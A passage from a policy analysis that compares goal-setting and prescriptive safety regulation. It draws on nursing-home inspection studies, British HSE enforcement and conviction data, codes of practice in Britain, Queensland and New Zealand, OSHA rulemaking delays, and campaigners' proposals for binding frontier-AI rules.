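The reply about criminal law also creates a difficulty for defenders of goals, because people should be able to know in advance what counts as a crime. Montana's highest court, for example, struck down a speed limit that required drivers only to be "reasonable and prudent". Kalderimis, Nixon and Smith, in *Certainty and Discretion in New Zealand Regulation*, trace the wider principle from the Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey to the senior British judge Lord Bingham, who argued that law, not official discretion, should ordinarily settle questions of liability. But Bingham accepted some discretion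 as long as the law constrained it. Kalderimis and colleagues add that broad standards can sometimes give people more certainty than rules, especially when combined with other measures.

### Nursing homes in Australia and the United States

The best-known evidence for that possibility comes from Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), who had expected the opposite. *The Politics of Legalism* compared nursing-home inspections in Australia and the United States. In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards, including one that called for a homelike environment and another that required staff to respect residents' dignity. American inspectors had more than 500 federal standards by 1986, and most were checking over a thousand once state rules were included.

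Diver had suggested measuring a rule's transparency by how often people agree when they apply it, and the Australian study did something similar. In about 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria, an experienced nurse inspected the home at the same time as the official team. The nurse and the team separately decided whether the home met each standard, needed to act or needed to act urgently. The reliability of their total scores was 0.93, where 1 means perfect consistency. Even on the homelike environment, they gave the same rating in 88% of homes before discussing their ratings.

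For the United States, Braithwaite and Braithwaite relied on three earlier studies, each of which sent two teams to the same homes.

| Study | Homes | Timing of the two inspections | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 20 | About a month apart | Both teams cited 8% of the 437 deficiencies |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | At the same time | Both teams cited 58% of the deficiencies |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day apart | The second team also cited 25% of the regulations that the first team had cited |

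The large gap between the Australian and American figures can't show how much more consistent the Australian inspectors were, because the figures measure different things. The Australian figure compares total scores, while the American percentages count only the faults that inspectors cited. Suppose two inspectors check 500 rules and each cites 20 breaches, five of which are the same. Only 25% of one inspector's citations match the other's, yet they agree on 470 of the 500 rules, or 94%.

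Braithwaite and Braithwaite answer part of this. They watched 44 inspections in the United States and found that inspectors often ticked a rule as met without checking it or discussing it with colleagues, so much of the apparent agreement would mean little. Nobody could keep so many rules in mind, so inspectors forgot some and used a familiar few repeatedly. They often decided that something was wrong before looking for a rule to cite, and they might find one, three or none depending on how hard they looked. A longer rulebook gave them more discretion because they had more rules to choose from.

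Precise requirements also encouraged firms to focus on looking compliant during inspections. If an inspection counted how many residents took part in activities, managers could wheel in sleeping residents. Some managers told the researchers that they could fool most inspectors with good paperwork.

The Australian system also had weaknesses. Two inspectors can agree because both missed the same problem. American inspectors watched staff hand out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, while Australian inspectors consistently missed such errors. The Australian study also did not test whether inspectors from different states would agree, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspected that they would not. They acknowledged that every study they used was small and flawed, and that their main conclusion might be wrong. A later American article by Harkins cites numerous studies since the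 1990s that found nursing-home inspections unreliable, which supports the American half of the comparison but doesn't show that the number of rules was the cause.

The broad Australian standards did not produce agreement by themselves either. Industry, unions, consumer groups and governments had negotiated them, and 93% of the homes' directors of nursing had attended a course on them. Inspectors discussed the evidence on each standard among themselves and then with the managers. Day and Klein, in *The Regulation of Nursing Homes* (1987), had warned that the way inspectors work may matter as much as the formal rules.

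The study is therefore good evidence against a rulebook that no inspector can master, but it did not test a short list of precise rules. Diver had already warned that as rules become more precise, compliance may eventually fall because the relevant provision is harder to find and apply. Supporters of prescription can accept this and ask for a few rules on the most important matters.

### Demands for binding AI rules

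Campaigners for binding AI rules tend to talk more about trust than about the cost of legal advice. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026) accuses each of the three leading developers of having walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over the previous two years, with no external standard to prevent it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but ARI says none of these laws requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk.

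ARI wants the government to set mandatory standards and penalise developers that fail to meet them. Developers would have to test a model before release and add safeguards if it had dangerous abilities. The government would check compliance itself until a market of independent assessors developed, and it could restrict or pause a model that posed a substantial risk to public safety. ARI also opposes a safe harbour, so a developer that complied with the federal rules could still be liable under other laws.

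Some of these demands would limit the government's discretion too. In June 2026 the Trump administration in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme and wants Congress to replace it with a fair and clearly defined procedure, so that penalties don't depend on "political whims". An AI company that dislikes regulation might still prefer a published rule to an unpredictable order from an official.

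When ARI published these demands, the Senate Commerce Committee was preparing to consider frontier AI legislation, and the three leading developers had each published a blueprint for a federal law. ARI found the same gap in every proposal at the time as in the state laws. It also complained that most of the proposals started from principles, which seldom give legislators a usable text on their own.

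Other campaigners want to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it.

A ban is clearly prescriptive because it names an act to avoid. A requirement to get approval before release is harder to classify, because the duty to apply is precise but the official who decides may use a test as broad as "reasonably practicable". Diver observed that the criteria for licences tend to be vaguer than those for prohibitions, because officials have to predict future conduct and weigh many effects at once. ARI's demand that safety practices "adequately address" the risks is just as broad. A licensing law with such a test would give developers little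 extra certainty about what to do. Its main attraction for campaigners who distrust the companies is that the government, not the company, would make the final decision before the public faced the risk.

An older objection to prescriptive rules is that nobody yet knows what they should require. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, thought it premature to write specific safety tests into law, for much the same reasons that Schuett and colleagues gave a year later. Like Schuett and colleagues, they were more willing to require developers to report on their models.

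Toner and Fist also had doubts about numerical thresholds. A law could apply to every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which is fairly easy to measure, but developers would have a reason to count it creatively. Toner and Fist compared this to American financial regulation, where people split large transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. The invented £500 payment limit for agents has the same weakness, because ten payments of £499 would be allowed. A regulator could add a daily limit and then a rule about linked accounts, but each addition would make the rulebook longer.

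### Predictions about enforcement, updating and small firms

If the argument for prescriptive rules is right, regulators should be able to act before anyone is hurt, because an inspector can see that a safety guard is missing without first deciding what was reasonable. Enforcement cases should be cheaper to bring and harder to dispute, and similar breaches should lead to similar results. The argument would be weaker if inspectors enforced only the rules they remembered, or if firms often passed inspections while remaining dangerous.

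The case for prescriptive rules accepts that they can become outdated, but it depends on governments revising them before firms waste much money or exploit many gaps. Rules should therefore last longest where they cover something stable, such as guards on power presses or the reporting of serious incidents. A rule that lists the dangerous abilities of this year's AI agents will need much more frequent revision, and a legislature may not have time for it.

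Small firms should gain the most from prescriptive rules, since they can least afford advice and often have no safety specialist. They will probably understand a short list of rules better than a general duty, and comply with it more often. That advantage will shrink as the list grows, and a firm with five employees may need to pay a consultant to explain the rules instead of the duty.

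## Can goals and codes be enforced?

Researchers have rarely compared goals and prescriptive rules directly. Decker, who finished his study in 2015, found "limited empirical work" comparing them. One difficulty is that hardly any regulator uses either approach in a pure form, because regulators attach guidelines and safe harbours to goals and make exceptions to rules. Decker also found that some firms mistook a move towards goals for laxer enforcement. British enforcement data can help test that impression, because they show how often inspectors act before anyone is hurt and, less clearly, what happens when a firm fights a case.

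### Notices and prosecutions

Most enforcement in Britain happens outside court. According to HSE's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025), inspectors completed more than 13,200 inspections and issued more than 4,400 notices in the year to March 2025. About 3,200 were improvement notices, and about 1,200 were prohibition notices, which stop work that puts people at risk of death or serious injury. HSE completed 246 prosecutions in the same year, about one for every 18 notices.

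The figures for 2025/26 are slightly higher. Bridges' *HSE steps up scrutiny of workplace health risks* reports 14,997 inspections, more than 4,800 notices, 265 prosecutions and fines of over £34 million. But HSE put the number of prosecutions at 250 at its annual meeting in July 2026, according to the law firm Gordons' *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026).

Notices suit broad duties because an inspector can issue one without waiting for an injury or persuading a jury. Britain's asbestos regulations, for example, are management-based. They require whoever is responsible for a non-domestic building to find out whether it contains asbestos and to manage the risk. In 2024/25 inspectors visited 303 schools and nearly 300 local authority premises to check how they managed asbestos. About one duty holder in ten had failings serious enough for an improvement notice.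 The inspectors could therefore judge an organisation's own safety system, at least for a hazard they had known about for decades.

HSE has also acted against the less familiar danger of poor health checks. Bridges describes HSE's first prohibition notice against an occupational health provider, a business that other firms pay to check whether work is making their employees ill. The provider's staff were unqualified and unsupervised, and HSE judged that their poor checks put workers at risk of serious and irreversible harm.

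It is harder to tell how much these visits change. In HSE's survey, 77% of duty holders said they had taken action as a result of a visit. According to WorkSafe New Zealand's *WorkSafe strengthens frontline capability and practical support to make work safer* (2026), 95% of the surveyed workplaces that identified improvements after an assessment had made them or were making them. Both figures rely on what firms told the regulator, and few firms would want to admit ignoring an inspector.

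### What the conviction rate measures

HSE reported a conviction rate of 96% for 2024/25, and Gordons gives 88% for the following year. Failed prosecutions rose from about 10 to about 30, numbers small enough that the drop may not be the start of a trend. Both rates are high, but neither shows that a general duty is easy to prove.

HSE's inspectors decided whether to prosecute until 2022, when its in-house lawyers took over that decision. The lawyers can prosecute only if they first find a realistic prospect of conviction and then decide that a prosecution is in the public interest. A regulator that follows this test should win most of its cases under almost any law, because it drops the weak ones before they reach court.

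Defendants also plead guilty early in 95% of HSE's roughly 300 prosecutions a year, according to HMCPSI's *An inspection of legal casework in the Health and Safety Executive* (2025), a review by the inspectorate of the Crown Prosecution Service. HMCPSI examined 26 files and thought the lawyers' decisions were good. But it expected a guilty plea in 20 of the cases, and HSE had decided not to prosecute in the other six. The review therefore provides little evidence of how HSE fares against a firm that contests the charge.

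HSE's success rate also depends on how it counts cases. 2 Hare Court pointed out in 2018 that the rate left out cases that prosecutors dropped or courts dismissed. Among cases that reached a verdict, one guilty verdict was enough to count as a success. If a firm faced three charges, pleaded guilty to one and had the other two dropped, HSE would count the case as a success despite winning only a third of the charges. Counting by offence gives lower figures, with HSE succeeding on between 72% and 86% of the offences it prosecuted each year from 1997/98 to 2000/01, based on the numbers in Hansard (2002).

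The most useful figures, which are also the oldest, come from Hansard (1993), where a minister separated the contested charges from the rest. The figures cover HSE's factory and agricultural inspectors and, from 1990, its quarry inspectors. Together, these inspectors brought roughly 2,300 to 2,500 charges a year.

| Year | Conviction rate when the defendant pleaded not guilty | Conviction rate for all charges |
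|---|---|---|
| 1987/88 | 41% | 88% |
| 1988/89 | 61% | 90% |
| 1989/90 | 49% | 88% |
| 1990/91 | 47% | 86% |
| 1991/92 (provisional) | 47% | 88% |

HSE thus lost about half of the charges that defendants contested, at a time when its overall conviction rate was similar to today's. The result may differ now that lawyers screen the cases. The table also combines general duties with detailed regulations, so it can't show which caused the losses.

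### General duties against specific regulations

HSE does not publish the figures needed for a fair comparison of conviction rates under the two kinds of law. Its public register lists convictions since April 1999 and the provision breached in each. A researcher could count convictions under section 2 or under the asbestos regulations, but could not calculate a rate because the register leaves out acquittals.

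HSE's *Evidential stage* warns prosecutors that they may need more evidence to prove a failure to do what was reasonably practicable than to prove a breach of an absolute duty. Although section 40 makes the defendant prove that it could not reasonably have done more, in practice the prosecutor still has to answer the defendant's experts and persuade the court that a better precaution was available.

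Prosecutions of directors succeed less often than others. SHP reported a conviction rate of 79% under section 37, which covers directors and senior managers, compared with HSE's general rate of 93%. Only 23 people were convicted, so the sample is small. The prosecution must also prove the director's own part in the offence, which may explain the gap better than the breadth of the company's duty does.

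Even a full set of figures would be hard to interpret, because prosecutors decide which law to use. A contributor to the IOSH forums (2021), a discussion site for safety professionals, said firms were habitually charged under the Act partly because it once carried higher fines than the regulations. In a legal survey by IOSH (2024), one lawyer said the Robens committee had wanted notices to be the main means of enforcement, with prosecutions under sections 2 and 3 only for the worst breaches. The lawyer thought prosecutors now used these sections much more freely. If prosecutors choose a general duty when the facts are especially bad, charges under it will have a high conviction rate even if a breach is harder to prove.

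### How often codes matter

No one seems to have published a count of how often British courts rely on approved codes. The register can't be used to make one, because it lists breaches of Acts and regulations, and departing from a code is not an offence in itself. The section 17 presumption probably rarely comes up at trial. If 5% of about 300 defendants a year do not plead guilty early, that leaves about 15 cases, and only some of them will have a relevant code.

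Codes may have more influence on notices. Section 23 of the 1974 Act lets an inspector refer to an approved code when telling a firm how to put something right. HSE publishes its notices, but someone would have to read them to count how many cite a code. The government does not readily provide even simpler totals. In UK Parliament's *Work at Height Regulations 2005* (2026), the MP Kevin Hollinrake asked how many notices HSE had issued in 2024–25 for breaches of those regulations that put non-employees at risk. The minister, Stephen Timms, replied with a link to the public register.

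The claim that codes make a general duty easier to enforce therefore depends on the wording of the statute and on individual cases such as Amey's. A firm that has ignored a clear code is plausibly more likely to plead guilty, but the available figures can't separate that effect from the strength of the other evidence or the discount for an early plea.

### Australia and New Zealand change the status of codes

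Some governments have given codes more legal force than Britain has. Since 1 July 2018, section 26A of Queensland's *Work Health and Safety Act 2011* has required duty holders to follow an approved code or manage the risk in another way that is at least as protective.

The Queensland government ordered a review of its safety regulator after six deaths in October 2016, four on a ride at the Dreamworld theme park and two at a construction site at Eagle Farm racecourse. The reviewer, Tim Lyons, recommended restoring the status that codes of practice had held under the state's earlier safety law. Codes had lost that status when Queensland adopted Australia's model legislation, under which a court may use a code as evidence of what a firm could have done.

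The change affects what an inspector has to show. A British firm that departs from a code need only have met the general duty, but a Queensland firm must use a method that matches the code's protection. A British firm that hears only cautious advice from its lawyers may already act as if the Queensland rule applied. The Queensland rule also helps inspectors issue notices, because they can treat an unjustified departure from a code as a breach of the Act.

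New South Wales introduced a similar duty on 1 July 2026. Five months is too short to judge its effect on injuries or prosecutions. Queensland has had its duty for more than eight years, but a simple comparison of injuries before and after 2018 would be misleading, because the same reforms created an offence of industrial manslaughter and the deaths that prompted them had also made employers more anxious about safety. A good evaluation would have to compare hazards that have an approved code with similar hazards that do not.

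In 2025 Brooke van Velden, New Zealand's minister for workplace relations and safety, announced plans to make approved codes a safe harbour for firms that follow them. She argued that firms did too much, or worried about the wrong things, because they did not know when they had done enough.

Queensland's reform makes it harder for a firm to justify doing less than the code, while the New Zealand plan would make it harder for the regulator to demand more. If a country adopted both, its codes would be close to prescriptive rules with an exception for equally safe methods. New Zealand's safe harbour carries the greater risk if a code is wrong, because a firm could follow the code, injure someone and still have a defence.

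Someone also has to write New Zealand's codes, and a safe harbour would not help a firm in an industry without one. In 2025/26 WorkSafe New Zealand launched a new approved code for forestry and worked on three more for agriculture and residential construction.

### Montana's speed limit

Montana's "reasonable and prudent" speed limit is an example of a state enforcing a broad duty without any such detail. Montana returned to this old rule for daytime drivers after Congress abolished the national speed limit in 1995. The rule listed factors to consider, such as traffic, visibility and road conditions, but set no numerical limit.

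In 1996 a patrol officer stopped Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles per hour on a two-lane highway. The officer thought this was too fast for the road but did not say at trial what speed would have been legal. In December 1998 the Montana Supreme Court held that the rule was too vague because drivers could not tell in advance what speed would break the law, and because it left that decision to the officer who stopped them. Montana set numerical limits in 1999.

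A safety code could have solved much of this problem. If the state had published a speed it considered safe on each kind of road in good weather, drivers would have known what was enough to comply, and anyone who drove faster would have had to explain why. Speeding is also a poor subject for a broad duty. Police deal with it constantly, roads are fairly similar and a number is easy to check, so speeding meets nearly all of Diver's conditions for a precise rule.

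The general duty clause in the US *Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970* is a broad duty that has lasted. The federal regulator, OSHA, uses it mainly where no specific standard applies. In *National Realty*, a 1973 case, a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator had to name the steps the employer should have taken and show that they were feasible and likely to help. This is fair to employers, but it leaves OSHA with much of the work of writing a small code for each case. In Britain, codes published in advance and a burden of proof on the defendant reduce that work. Enforcement may therefore depend less on how broad a duty is than on who has to prove what a good precaution would have been.

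### The same duties with less enforcement

British health and safety prosecutions have fallen sharply over the past ten years, although the general duties have stayed the same. British Safety Council's *HSE flags fall in convictions for safety breaches as concern* reports 672 convictions in 2015/16. DWF's *HSE Statistics and Falling Prosecutions* (2022) reports 199 cases in 2020/21, the first full year of the pandemic. British Safety Council's *HSE inspections up, but prosecutions down over past year* shows that prosecutions then partly recovered before falling again. The numbers of inspectors and the earlier inspection totals come from ministers' answers on Parallel Parliament.

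| Year | Cases | Inspections | Inspectors (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015/16 | 672 convictions | about 18,000 | 1,018 |
| 2017/18 | 493 convictions | about 20,000 | 976 |
| 2019/20 | 325 prosecutions | – | 971 |
| 2020/21 | 199 prosecutions | – | – |
| 2022/23 | 216 prosecutions | 16,800 | – |
| 2024/25 | 246 prosecutions | over 13,200 | – |
| 2025/26 | 265 prosecutions | 14,997 | 899 |

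The sources differ in what they count. The 2017/18 figure includes Scottish cases, for example, and the latest total of 899 inspectors, from Parallel Parliament's *Health and Safety Executive* (2025), includes trainees and managers. Only 666 of them were in the grades that carry out most operational work. Differences in counting are still too small to explain the decline in cases.

The form of the law did not change over the ten years, so it cannot explain a fall of about 60%. The number of inspectors fell by only about 12%, which cannot explain all of it either. Cases have become larger, which may be part of the reason. A new sentencing guideline raised fines in 2016, and according to 2 Hare Court, 45 cases in 2017/18 ended in fines above £500,000, compared with five in the year before the guideline. The average fine per case was £18,765 in 2004/05, according to Personnel Today, and is now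 about £138,000, based on figures in Gordons. A firm facing a fine of that size has good reason to hire experts, and HSE has to prepare for them.

Reduced funding is another likely cause. Prospect, the inspectors' union, calculated that HSE's funding in 2021–22 was 43% lower in real terms than in 2009–10, and that staff numbers had fallen by 35% since 2010. It also reported that HSE was cancelling a record share of the investigations it was supposed to carry out. Prospect has an interest in higher funding, but the ministers' figures also show a long decline in the number of inspectors, from 1,234 in 2010/11.

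Policy had an even larger effect on local councils, which enforce the same Act in most shops and offices, and it did so without any amendment to the Act's duties. Borley and Page, in *A reflection on the current local authority led regulation model*, report that councils' proactive inspections fell by 77% after HSE issued guidance that steered them away from low- and medium-risk premises.

The Act's early years also suggest that a regulator with general duties can prosecute often if it has the staff and the will. HSE's investigations led to prosecutions for 2,956 offences in 1975, according to Hansard (2003), and for between about 1,900 and 2,800 in every year from then until the early 1990s. Many of the early cases, though, probably relied on older, detailed laws that were still in force. Tombs and Whyte were right that enforcement later collapsed, but their evidence is a stronger criticism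 of governments than of goal-setting law.

New Zealand, like Great Britain, has general duties and approved codes, but its population is less than a tenth the size. In 2025/26, WorkSafe New Zealand completed 12,880 workplace assessments, not far below HSE's 14,997 inspections, and issued 5,676 improvement and prohibition notices, more than HSE did. An assessment may be a shorter visit than a British inspection, and HSE's total excludes inspections by councils. Even so, the figures show that two countries with similar laws can enforce them at very different rates.

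### Do inspections prevent injuries?

The best evidence on inspections comes from California. Their effect is usually hard to measure because inspectors go to dangerous workplaces, which have more injuries than the ones they leave alone. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson avoided this problem in a 2012 article in *Science* by studying inspections that the state's regulator had assigned at random within high-hazard industries. They matched 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have chosen but did not.

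Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspections cost jobs, reduced sales or put firms out of business. This is good evidence that inspections can prevent harm. But California's inspectors enforce many detailed standards, so the study can't show whether inspections would achieve as much under a general duty. They might achieve more, because the inspector can explain what the duty means in that workplace, or less, because the firm can dispute what it requires.

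Penalties also seem to matter. In a 2016 systematic review, Emile Tompa and colleagues found strong evidence that inspections that led to penalties reduced injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties had no effect. Much of this research is North American. British notices do not carry a fine, but HSE charges firms for the time its inspectors spend on serious breaches. It is uncertain whether this charge is enough to have the same effect.

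These findings make the fall in British inspections worrying, but deaths at work have fallen too, from 171 in 2010/11 (Borley and Page) to 126 in 2025/26 (Scottish Legal News, *Great Britain remains among safest places to work as 126 workplace deaths*). Employment has moved away from some dangerous industries, although Borley and Page cite an estimate that this accounted for only 24% of an earlier ten-year fall in deaths. Better machinery and medical care may also have prevented some deaths. The national figures cannot show whether more inspections would have reduced deaths further.

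### Injuries that nobody reports

Many workplace injuries never reach the regulator, although deaths are hard to hide. According to 2 Hare Court's *Work Injuries and Ill-Health*, workers reported about 700,000 injuries in a national survey in 2019/20, but employers reported only about 65,000 to the authorities. Much of this gap is legitimate, because employers need to report only certain injuries, such as those that keep someone from normal work for more than seven days. The injuries that employers should have reported but didn't are a problem for any regulator that uses reports to decide where to inspect, because a firm that conceals its accidents will look safer than one that reports them.

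The survey is the better guide to the total, and it shows no great improvement. HSE (2025) put the number of injured workers at 680,000 for 2024/25. Disease takes much longer to appear. HSE links about 12,000 lung disease deaths each year to past exposures at work, some of them decades ago, so the deaths reflect Britain's past control of asbestos and dust more than its current control.

### Britain and the United States

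Defenders of goal-setting law sometimes point to Britain's low rate of deaths at work. Britain had 138 such deaths in 2023/24, or about 0.4 for every 100,000 workers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 5,283 in 2023, or 3.5 for every 100,000 full-time workers. On these figures, American workers were about eight times as likely to die at work.

Much of the difference comes from what each country counts. The American total includes road crashes during work and suicides at work, which the British total leaves out. Transport accounted for 1,942 of the American deaths, and violence, including suicide, for another 740. Without these deaths, the American rate would be about 1.7, or four times the British one. This adjustment removes too much, because Britain also counts workers killed by vehicles on a site and those killed by violence at work. On a common definition, the American rate is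 therefore probably between four and eight times the British one.

That is still a large gap, but the two economies also differ. More Americans work in logging, oil and gas, and other dangerous industries, and the United States has a different health care system and weaker trade unions. HSE's *Latest annual work-related fatalities published* warns that even its own international comparisons, which use statistical models to account for some of these differences, are estimates and should not be used to rank countries.

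American workplace deaths have also fallen under a more prescriptive system, from about 38 a day in 1970 to 15 a day in 2023 by OSHA's count. New Zealand, whose law is much closer to Britain's, has a considerably higher death rate than Britain. If goal-setting law were the main reason for Britain's success, New Zealand should have done better. Even a more exact comparison of American and British death rates would compare two mixed systems, because the United States has a general duty clause and Britain has many detailed regulations.

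## Do codes keep up with change?

Codes should be easier to update than regulations, since Parliament does not vote on them. But section 16 of the 1974 Act does not oblige HSE to revise them, and some have gone decades between editions.

### Reviewing the codes

In 1994 the Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, reviewed all British safety law. According to Löfstedt, it found that people generally did not understand the limited role of codes, and it promised to re-examine their coverage, style and practical value. A 1995 consultation concluded that codes should continue to support legal duties, but only in specific circumstances.

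Sixteen years later, Löfstedt heard that many of HSE's 53 codes, on subjects from asbestos to the safety of children on farms, still needed work. Contributors to his review valued codes as the link between broad duties and everyday practice, but he found some out of date and others too long, technical and complex. Some readers could not tell regulations, code and guidance apart in HSE publications. In *The Government response to the Löfstedt Report* (2011), the UK Government said that trying to be comprehensive had produced complex, legalistic documents that confused the firms they were meant to help.

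HSE began its review with 32 of the 52 codes that remained in 2012. Two needed no further consultation. According to CMS's *HSE Consultation On Proposals To Review HSE Approved Codes Of Practice* (2012), HSE proposed to revise, merge or withdraw 15 of the others by the end of 2013, and to make minor changes or none to the remaining 15 by the end of 2014. It also suggested limiting each code to 32 pages, except in exceptional circumstances.

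The consultation drew 413 responses. Clyde & Co's *Approved Codes Of Practice* reports that about 90% of respondents approved of the main mergers, but 70% opposed a page limit and wanted codes to be as long as necessary to make the legal duties clear. Löfstedt's complaint about length was harder to act on than it looked, because a shorter code can leave a firm with more to work out for itself.

The most disputed proposal was to withdraw L21, the general code on managing health and safety. L21 explained duties that apply to almost every employer, including the duty to assess risks. HSE considered it too generic to give the practical guidance a code should contain, and wanted to replace it with guidance for different kinds of business. Respondents split almost evenly, with 52% against. The Office of Rail Regulation's *Consultation on proposals to review HSE's ACOPs* defended L21 as important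 in establishing how to carry out an adequate risk assessment. IOSH, the professional body for safety specialists, started a petition to save it.

HSE withdrew L21 in 2013. The duty to assess risks remained in regulations, but a prosecutor could no longer use the section 17 presumption against an employer who ignored the code's explanation of that duty. In exchange, HSE could change its advice without a minister's consent.

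HSE's decisions on this first group would have reduced the total from 52 codes to about 42. Hartlepool Borough Council's *Finance and Corporate Services Health and Safety Consultative Group Portfolio Decision Schedule* (2013) lists most of these decisions. Five codes on explosive atmospheres became one, two asbestos codes became one and two gas codes became one. HSE decided to withdraw three others, including L21. A code on chemical safety data sheets also lost its purpose when the law behind it changed.

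The number in force today is probably lower. For example, HSE replaced its construction code with ordinary guidance when new construction regulations took effect in 2015. There seems to be no reliable current total, and it can't be counted from HSE's public list, which mixes codes with guidance and with editions that HSE has since replaced.

### How long a revision takes

The gaps between editions vary widely.

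| Code | Earlier edition | Next edition | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace conditions (L24) | 1992 | 2013 | 21 years |
| Hazardous substances (L5) | 2005 | 2013 | 8 years |
| Lead at work (L132) | 2002 | HSE was considering early proposals in November 2024 | At least 22 years |

A code may still be current after a long gap between revisions. Advice on lighting a staircase may stay sound for decades, but the abilities of AI agents change within months. It is more useful to measure how long a regulator takes to correct a problem after someone points it out.

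By that measure, HSE did fairly well after Löfstedt's report. He criticised the codes in November 2011, and HSE published a new edition of the hazardous substances code in 2013. CMS's *Updated COSHH guidance published* describes the new edition's purpose as clarifying and simplifying practical advice. Two years is much quicker than the five that new regulations took on average before the Robens report. But much of the work was merging and tidying documents, and the government had given HSE a timetable.

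HSE planned to open 12-week consultations on six revised codes in May and June 2013. Hartlepool's safety manager warned that organisations might not have time to consider all of them properly. A regulator that revises codes rarely, and then many at once, may lose some of the practical knowledge that consultation should bring in.

Keeping the code up to date on workplace temperature has proved harder. The workplace code suggests minimum indoor temperatures of 16°C, or 13°C for strenuous work, but no maximum. In July 2022 the temperature in England passed 40°C for the first time. According to HSE (2025), its board agreed in January 2025 to send the minister proposals on managing extreme temperatures and heat stress. HRreview's *New rules could let workers stop in heatwaves* reports that HSE was not expected to set a legal maximum but would recommend that employers assess heat stress. They might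 then have to provide more breaks, shade and water, or move shifts to cooler hours.

In September 2026 HSE had still not opened a public consultation. When an MP asked about uniforms in extreme heat, the minister answered that HSE would be launching a consultation on the workplace code (Kyrke-Smith and Timms, 2026, *Employment*). Twenty months had passed since the board's decision, and more than four years since the record temperature. The proposals also covered ventilation and disposal bins in men's toilets, so simpler changes may have had to wait for a contested one.

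Another limit is that a code helps rules keep up with change only if the details likely to change are in the code. The lead regulations, for example, fix the levels of lead in blood at which an employer must normally stop someone working with lead, so HSE cannot tighten those levels by rewriting the lead code. HSE (2024) listed early proposals to amend the regulations and the code together.

HSE applied this idea to legionella in 2013. It kept the main recommendations in L8 and moved the technical advice into separate guidance that it could update more often. Only 71% of respondents supported the split, and Clyde & Co thought concern about having to look in several places might explain this. Because of the split, the section 17 presumption does not cover details such as the monthly temperature checks that Amey missed.

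### American rules

The best figures on how long prescriptive rules take come from *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. It covers the 58 significant standards (binding rules) that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) completed from 1981 to 2010. OSHA took an average of seven years and nine months to get from its first public announcement to the final text.

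| Period | Standards completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 24 | 5 years 10 months |
| 1990s | 23 | 9 years 10 months |
| 2000s | 10 | 7 years 7 months |
| All, including one in 2010 | 58 | 7 years 9 months |

The quickest OSHA standard took 15 months and the slowest, on scaffolds in construction, took 19 years. These figures leave out projects that OSHA had not finished. Its work on silica dust, for example, began in 1997 and produced a final standard only in 2016.

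Delays in rulemaking can have severe consequences. In 2006, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, recommended that OSHA issue a rule on combustible dust. The Senate HELP Committee recorded that a sugar dust explosion near Savannah, Georgia, killed 14 workers in 2008, and that iron dust killed five more in Gallatin, Tennessee, in 2011. The rule might not have prevented every death, but OSHA had not completed it before either accident. According to Democrats on the House Education and Workforce Committee, OSHA began work on an infectious disease rule in 2010 and was still working on it in 2022, despite the COVID-19 pandemic.

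Old rules can stay in force for even longer. Congress told OSHA to adopt existing industry and federal standards within two years of the 1970 Act taking effect, without its usual consultation. When GAO reported, about 200 industry standards were still the basis for hundreds of OSHA's requirements. OSHA had never changed the vast majority of them, despite decades of new machinery. The Robens committee had found similarly old rules in Britain.

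Much of the delay came from American procedure, not from the level of detail in the rules. Courts require OSHA to show that a standard is technically and economically feasible in each industry it covers, so staff must research how every industry uses a chemical or machine, often by visiting workplaces whose owners can refuse them entry. A survey of employers needs White House approval and takes at least a year to prepare. OSHA must also consult a panel of small businesses if a standard would significantly affect many of them, and it holds public hearings where opponents may cross-examine witnesses.

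Other American agencies write binding rules faster than OSHA. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that OSHA took 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency, and that the gap with some other agencies was larger. Congress or the courts had set timetables for nine of OSHA's 58 standards, and those took about four years and seven months on average, roughly half as long as the rest. For some of these, Congress had also excused OSHA from part of the usual procedure, so the deadline was not the only cause. Environmental officials told GAO that having a legal duty to review certain air pollution standards regularly helped. OSHA has no such duty for its standards, and HSE has none under section 16 for its codes.

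American inspectors can fill some of the gaps with the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. In 2009 OSHA used it against a large retailer after a holiday crowd crushed a worker to death, a danger that no standard covered. A general duty can therefore cover a new hazard before anyone writes a rule or code for it.

Britain and the United States are both trying to deal with extreme heat, so their progress can be compared directly. OSHA began work on a binding standard in October 2021 and proposed one in August 2024. J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* lists a further proposal for December 2026. ISHN's *New regulatory agenda updates OSHA standards action* quotes Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, who thinks a final standard is highly unlikely under the current administration. Neither country had finished by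 autumn 2026, although Britain needed only a new edition of a code.

HSE's revisions after 2011 took much less time than most OSHA rules, but the comparison overstates the advantage of codes. OSHA's figures cover significant new requirements that businesses might challenge in court, while HSE was mostly simplifying existing advice. HSE has moved more slowly when it has tried to add something employers may resist.

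### The two-metre rule

Changing a rule quickly does not necessarily improve it. Until 2005, British construction firms had a general duty to prevent falls and, for work at or above two metres, a more specific duty to select and use particular types of equipment. When the Health and Safety Commission consulted in 2004 on keeping this threshold, the construction industry split roughly in half.

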